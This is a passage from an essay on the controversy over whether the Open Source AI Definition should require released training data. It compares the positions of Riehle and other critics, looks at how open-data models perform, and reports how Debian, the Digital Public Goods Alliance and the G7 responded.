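Olmo 3.1 is slightly better than Qwen 3 at mathematics and much better at following instructions, but worse at programming and science. Apertus does much worse, though its data may not be the main reason. Ai2's previous chat model, OLMo 2, scored only 49.2 in mathematics, and much of the later improvement probably came from training the model to reason step by step before it answers.

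The newer Instella model, from September 2026, averaged 73.2 across twelve tests, compared with 72.0 for the smaller version of Olmo 3, 70.5 for Google's Gemma 4 E4B and 69.7 for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B. Small models with released data can therefore match open-weight models of similar size. Liu and colleagues did not compare Instella with the strongest open-weight systems, such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4, so their results are little evidence of how models with released data compare with those systems. In October 2026, Ai2 released software for training larger models of Instella's type, which activate only some of their weights for each token.

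Even Olmo 3 and Instella depend partly on data that nobody outside Alibaba can inspect. Ai2 made a dataset to train Olmo 3 to prefer better answers to worse ones, and Instella's developers reused it. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B wrote the better answers. Anyone can download these answers and repeat this stage of training, but Alibaba has not released the data it used to train Qwen3-32B. Kandpal and colleagues excluded text generated by models trained on unlicensed data, because it is not yet clear whether anyone can validly put such text under an open licence.

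## How Riehle's position compares with those of other critics

Nearly everyone who objected to the OSAID's data rule wanted developers to release more than a description of their training data. They disagreed about how much more, about what to call a system whose data nobody may share, and about whether the OSI should have written a definition at all. In his 2026 post, Riehle takes a side on some of these points and does not address others.

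### Whether the data is the source code

Security expert Bruce Schneier argues in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"* (2024) that the training data is a neural network's source code because "it's how the model gets programmed", so a definition that allows secret data makes no sense. Luca Antiga, chief technology officer of Lightning AI, relies on a weaker premise. He told BigDATAwire in *OSI Open AI Definition Stops Short of Requiring Open Data* (2024) that if the data is even a significant part of the source, the result is "an open source AI whose source is not open". A participant in the OSI forum thread *Proposal to handle Data Openness in the Open Source AI definition [RFC]* gives the example of a software project that nobody would call open source because it keeps two of its libraries proprietary, even though it documents them very well.

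All three rely on the comparison between training and compiling, which describes how developers create a model more accurately than how most people modify one. Paul Barker, who blogs about Linux and open source, makes an argument that doesn't depend on this comparison. In *The Open Source AI Definition is not fit for purpose*, he asks how a model would differ if its developers had left out some of the training data or added more. To find out, someone has to retrain the model with only that change. If they also have to replace data they can't get, they won't know which change caused the difference.

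Barker goes too far when he demands that people be able to reproduce a model exactly. The researchers who filtered biology texts out of a training set needed the original data but not identical weights.

At a discussion Barker led at the OggCamp conference in 2024, one person compared training data to a programmer's private working notes, which open source has never required anyone to publish. Others disagreed, and I think they were right, because the training code computes the weights from the data, while a compiler never reads the programmer's notes.

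Sam Johnston, a persistent critic on the OSI's forum, objects to a different step in the OSI's reasoning. In *Squaring the Circle of Open Source AI without Data*, he accuses its defenders of treating the ability to make *some* modifications, such as fine-tuning, as the ability to make *all* of them. Bradley Kühn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that supports free software projects, is less certain than any of these critics. In *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"*, Kühn (2024) calls openly licensed training data the ideal and the preferred form for modification. But he finds a model, which compresses its data into a table of numbers, "philosophically much more complicated" than a compiled program, and he doesn't yet know whether open data is the only way to respect users' rights.

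Riehle's standard concerns what people can do with a release, and he does not describe the training data as source code. This puts him closer to Barker and Johnston than to Schneier. He wants anyone to be able to modify the work "fully", so he probably would not consider fine-tuning sufficient either.

### Open licences or public access

Barker wants the complete data under an open licence. He accepts that no large language model could then qualify, because he believes openly licensed collections hold only a fraction of the text such models need. The Comma models of 2025 were trained on openly licensed text alone, so his rule would exclude less than he expected, though no model trained this way is yet among the best.

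Johnston would prefer open licences too, but would accept data that anyone can get for free. He supports a proposal by Karsten Wade, another participant, to keep the OSI's "open" and "public" classes and drop "obtainable" and "unshareable". He isn't troubled by the size of the datasets, since Amazon already hosts Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, for free. In *Squaring the Circle of Open Source AI without Data*, he writes that "absolutely nobody" is asking for the full release of datasets, although Barker asked for this before version 1.0 came out.

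Johnston worries most about paid data. In *Proprietary Data Considered Harmful to Open Source AI*, he points to the *New York Times*, which sued OpenAI and Microsoft and demanded the destruction of models trained on its articles. He argues that owners who make their living by selling access to their data can't let someone train a model on it and give the model away.

Someone replying in the same thread points out a weakness in his compromise. This critic would approve of a definition limited to open and public data, but notes that being able to read a web page does not give anyone the right to redistribute it. The Linux distribution Debian could not host such data even in its section for non-free software. Anyone rebuilding the model would therefore depend on the original host keeping the data online.

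Antiga is concerned with what a business can safely use. A company that adopts software under Apache 2.0, a common open source licence, knows that the developers won't sue it for using their code. He thinks a definition that leaves out the training data can't offer the same assurance about a model. This is a good argument for open licences on the data but a poor one for public access, although Johnston cites Antiga with approval. If the data is public but not openly licensed, a company can see whose work went into the model, but the owners keep the same legal claims. Open source software isn't completely safe legally either, because Apache 2.0 expressly gives no warranty that the code doesn't infringe anyone's rights.

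Riehle writes that a consortium could use only "open data" but does not define the phrase. He contrasts it with personal data that companies buy, so he would presumably reject the "obtainable" class. It is unclear whether he would accept ordinary web pages.

### What to call a system whose data can't be shared

Ben Cotton, who works for the software security company Kusari, would withhold the open source label from AI models that can't meet a strict definition. In *Can We Move Forward with the Open Source AI Definition?*, Cotton (2024) argues that the OSI wrote its software definition to protect users' rights and should not loosen the AI equivalent to accommodate such models. He adds that developers can always find plausible reasons for not sharing. This is a problem for the OSAID because outsiders who can't see the data can't easily judge those reasons.

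Denying a system the "open source" label need not condemn it. The OSPO Alliance (2025) quotes the view that a system trained on private medical records would be "nonfree" but that using it could still be ethical. Schneier agrees that the OSI has a point about medical data and suggests calling such systems "open weights". But a developer who satisfies the OSAID also publishes the training code and a detailed account of the data, so Schneier's term would group that developer with companies that publish only their weights.

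Other critics wanted to distinguish degrees of openness. One of the volunteers who worked on the OSAID posts as "zack" on LWN, a news site about free software. In a comment in the LWN thread *Open Source AI is open-washing by any way of looking at it*, zack (2024) writes that once he saw the OSI would not require the data, he argued for two separate terms, or else for levels 1 to 4 according to whether the data was open, public, obtainable or private. He regrets that his argument failed, but he still thinks the definition is better than nothing given the state of the industry, and expects it to have a good influence on regulation. In another comment, in LWN's *Comments on "OSI board AMA at All Things Open"* (2024), he warns against reducing the dispute to a rule that requiring data is good and not requiring it is bad.

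Harish Pillay made a similar proposal at a conference in Bangkok in March 2025. In *Open Data For Accountability* (2025), he proposes renaming version 1.0 the "Lesser OSAID" and writing a version 2 that requires full publication of the training data. The name alludes to the Lesser GPL, which is milder than the GPL, the best-known copyleft licence, because it lets proprietary programs use a free library. Pillay acknowledges that some data can't be published, and developers who depend on such data could still use the "Lesser OSAID" label.

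The argument against grades of openness is that companies will abuse them. In the forum thread *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, a defender of the OSI's approach warns that admitting such grades plays "into the hands of the open washers", and recalls that Microsoft's Shared Source Initiative blurred the line between open and not open in the early 2000s. This seems to me a fair objection to zack's four levels, because a company at level 4 could advertise "open source AI" without stating the level, but a much weaker objection to using two separate terms.

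In Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* (2024), Alek Tarkowski and Paul Keller think either tiers or a different name would have resolved the dispute most easily. They defend the OSI's choice from a developer's point of view, but observe that open data advocates have a different aim, which is to make more data free for everyone, whether or not anyone trains a model on it.

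Walter Scheirer, a computer scientist at Notre Dame, would define open source AI by what its users need. In *What should open source AI mean?* (Brooks, Craven and colleagues, 2025), he describes an interest group that needs only the weights to make its own custom assistant, and university researchers who need the data to study exactly how a model operates. He would call both a release of the weights alone and one that includes the data open source. This is a convincing account of what people need, but it would be hard to use as a definition because the same release could pass for one group and fail for the other.

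Riehle's distinction between "open models" and "true open source AI" resembles the two terms zack wanted. Riehle doesn't mention levels or data that developers are not allowed to share.

### Whether the OSI should have written a definition

Kühn argues that the OSI got the rule wrong because it hurried. Programmers had used free software widely for at least twelve years before the OSD appeared, and the OSI took most of the OSD's text from Debian's guidelines. In 2024, the OSI had only a few large language models to learn from and wanted a definition that some existing system could meet. He argues that this biased it towards accepting whatever the first developers had done. He also questions the absence of the novelists, painters and musicians whose work goes into training sets. He would have published "recommendations" instead, and expects a sound answer to take at least a decade. He fears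 that once companies rely on version 1.0, the OSI will find it almost impossible to withdraw the label from systems that already have it. He announced that he would stand for the OSI's board to get the definition repealed.

The Open Source Initiative had proposed a slower process in early 2023, ending in 2025. Its partners objected that the term "open source AI" might lose all meaning in the meantime and that EU regulators might define it without them. Kühn replies that the OSI never secured a trademark on "open source" and so can't stop Meta from using the words. That is true of Meta, but it doesn't address the concern about regulators, who can write a definition into law regardless of who owns the term.

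Barker likewise thinks a definition should follow a community, and he sees no independent community building large models. He also reports a concern from the OggCamp discussion that companies such as Meta could cite the OSAID when lobbying governments about AI rules. However, Meta publicly rejected the definition, according to Open Future, and its Llama models don't meet it.

Stephen O'Grady of the analyst firm RedMonk came to doubt the whole project. In *AI Conundrums* (July 2024), he agreed that people can't study a system fully or modify it deeply without its training data, but he thought requiring the data would cause as much trouble. Developers often don't know whether they may release what they trained on, and when in doubt they would choose a licence that isn't open. Companies that saw no way to qualify might stop caring what the OSI thought and call their models open source regardless,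 as Meta did. To show how strange data law can be, he recalled two datasets whose licences forbade combining them on disk, though the lawyers allowed the client to combine them in memory.

By October, O'Grady had concluded in RedMonk's *The Narrows Bridge* that nobody should extend the term "open source" to AI. The OSI had to explain four classes of data, while its critics could say in one sentence that it no longer required everything. O'Grady wanted a new name, just as companies that wanted commercial restrictions on their software had adopted "fair source". Purists could then worry less about the data because nobody would be claiming the four freedoms.

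Riehle doesn't object to the term, which he uses himself, and he doesn't criticize the OSI's process in his post. None of these critics makes his main objection to open models, which is that they won't produce a commercial community. Comments by two contributors to Brooks and colleagues help to test that objection. Erik Erlandson of Red Hat recalls that his company built its business on packaging software that customers could in principle have compiled themselves. He expects similar businesses to grow up around fully reproducible models, because people who have the ingredients may still lack the computers and expertise to use them. Riehle's argument doesn't include a mechanism of this kind.

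His colleague Jason Brooks points out that small organisations already modify, redistribute and collaborate on downloadable models, while only very large ones could retrain them. If Riehle means a community of companies that adapt models, that community already exists. He may still be right about companies that jointly develop a model's next version.

| Critic | Training data to be released | If it can't be shared | Wider complaint |
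|---|---|---|---|
| Barker | All, under an open licence | No label | No community yet to define |
| Schneier | All | "Open weights" | Industry influence |
| Johnston | All, at least publicly accessible | No label | OSI dismissed objections |
| Antiga | All, openly | Expects the market to add conditions | None; credits OSI with raising the issue |
| Kühn | Ideally all, under free licences | Undecided | Too early |
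| zack | All for the top label | Second term or lower level | None |
| Pillay | All | "Lesser OSAID" | None |
| O'Grady | Either rule causes problems | New term for all AI | The attempt itself |
| Riehle | Probably all | Silent | Silent |

### How institutions responded

The Digital Public Goods Alliance, a UN-endorsed initiative that certifies technology as a public good, had a representative at the workshop that led to the Open Source Initiative's *Data Governance in Open Source AI* (2025). The alliance did not adopt the OSI's rule, and Cotton reported in December 2024 that it would continue to certify AI systems only if their training data was published.

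The reaction was unfriendly in Debian, whose guidelines were the basis for the OSI's original definition. In the mailing list thread *Concerns regarding the "Open Source AI Definition" 1.0-RC2* (2024), Jonathan Carter asked why the OSI had created "such an incredibly lax definition" and accused it of staying silent while Meta misused the term. Another participant responded to the accusation of silence by citing a July 2023 article in which the OSI said that Llama 2's licence was not open source. Debian can set a stricter rule for the models it distributes without the OSI's agreement.

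The supporters of grades had more success with governments. On 29 May 2026, the digital ministers of the G7 approved a non-binding *Vision on AI openness opportunities and shared language*, which states that openness "exists on a spectrum" and proposes four labels:

- **Open Source AI with Open Data:** weights, code and the full training data, all under an open source licence.
- **Open Source AI:** the same, except that a developer may describe data instead of releasing it where sharing is legally or technically impossible.
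- **Open Weights AI:** weights and the code to run them, under an open source licence.
- **Weights Available AI:** weights and the code to run them, under a licence that restricts their use.

OSI staff helped to draft this text over three months, so the organisation helped to write a graded standard after insisting on a single pass-or-fail one in 2024. The Open Source Initiative (2026) notes that the second label allows fewer exceptions than the OSAID. Developers must release any data they can share, which the OSAID's three clauses don't require. The result is close to Pillay's plan with the names reversed, because systems with unshareable data keep the plain name and those that release everything get a longer one.

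The top label does not settle the argument between Barker and Johnston. It requires the full data under an open source licence, but a licence on a collection of web pages doesn't cover the pages themselves. The ministers don't say whether such a collection qualifies.

In RedMonk's *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights* (2026), O'Grady classified 68 prominent models as closed (28), open weights (20) or weights available (20). None qualified as open source AI, with or without open data. He left out OLMo and Pythia, which release their data, because he did not consider them competitive with the rest. In 2024 he feared companies would ignore a definition they couldn't meet. He now suspects this would do no harm, because they could call their models "open weights" and leave "open source" to software. By September, RedMonk (2026) was tracking 96 models, 51 per cent of them open in some way.
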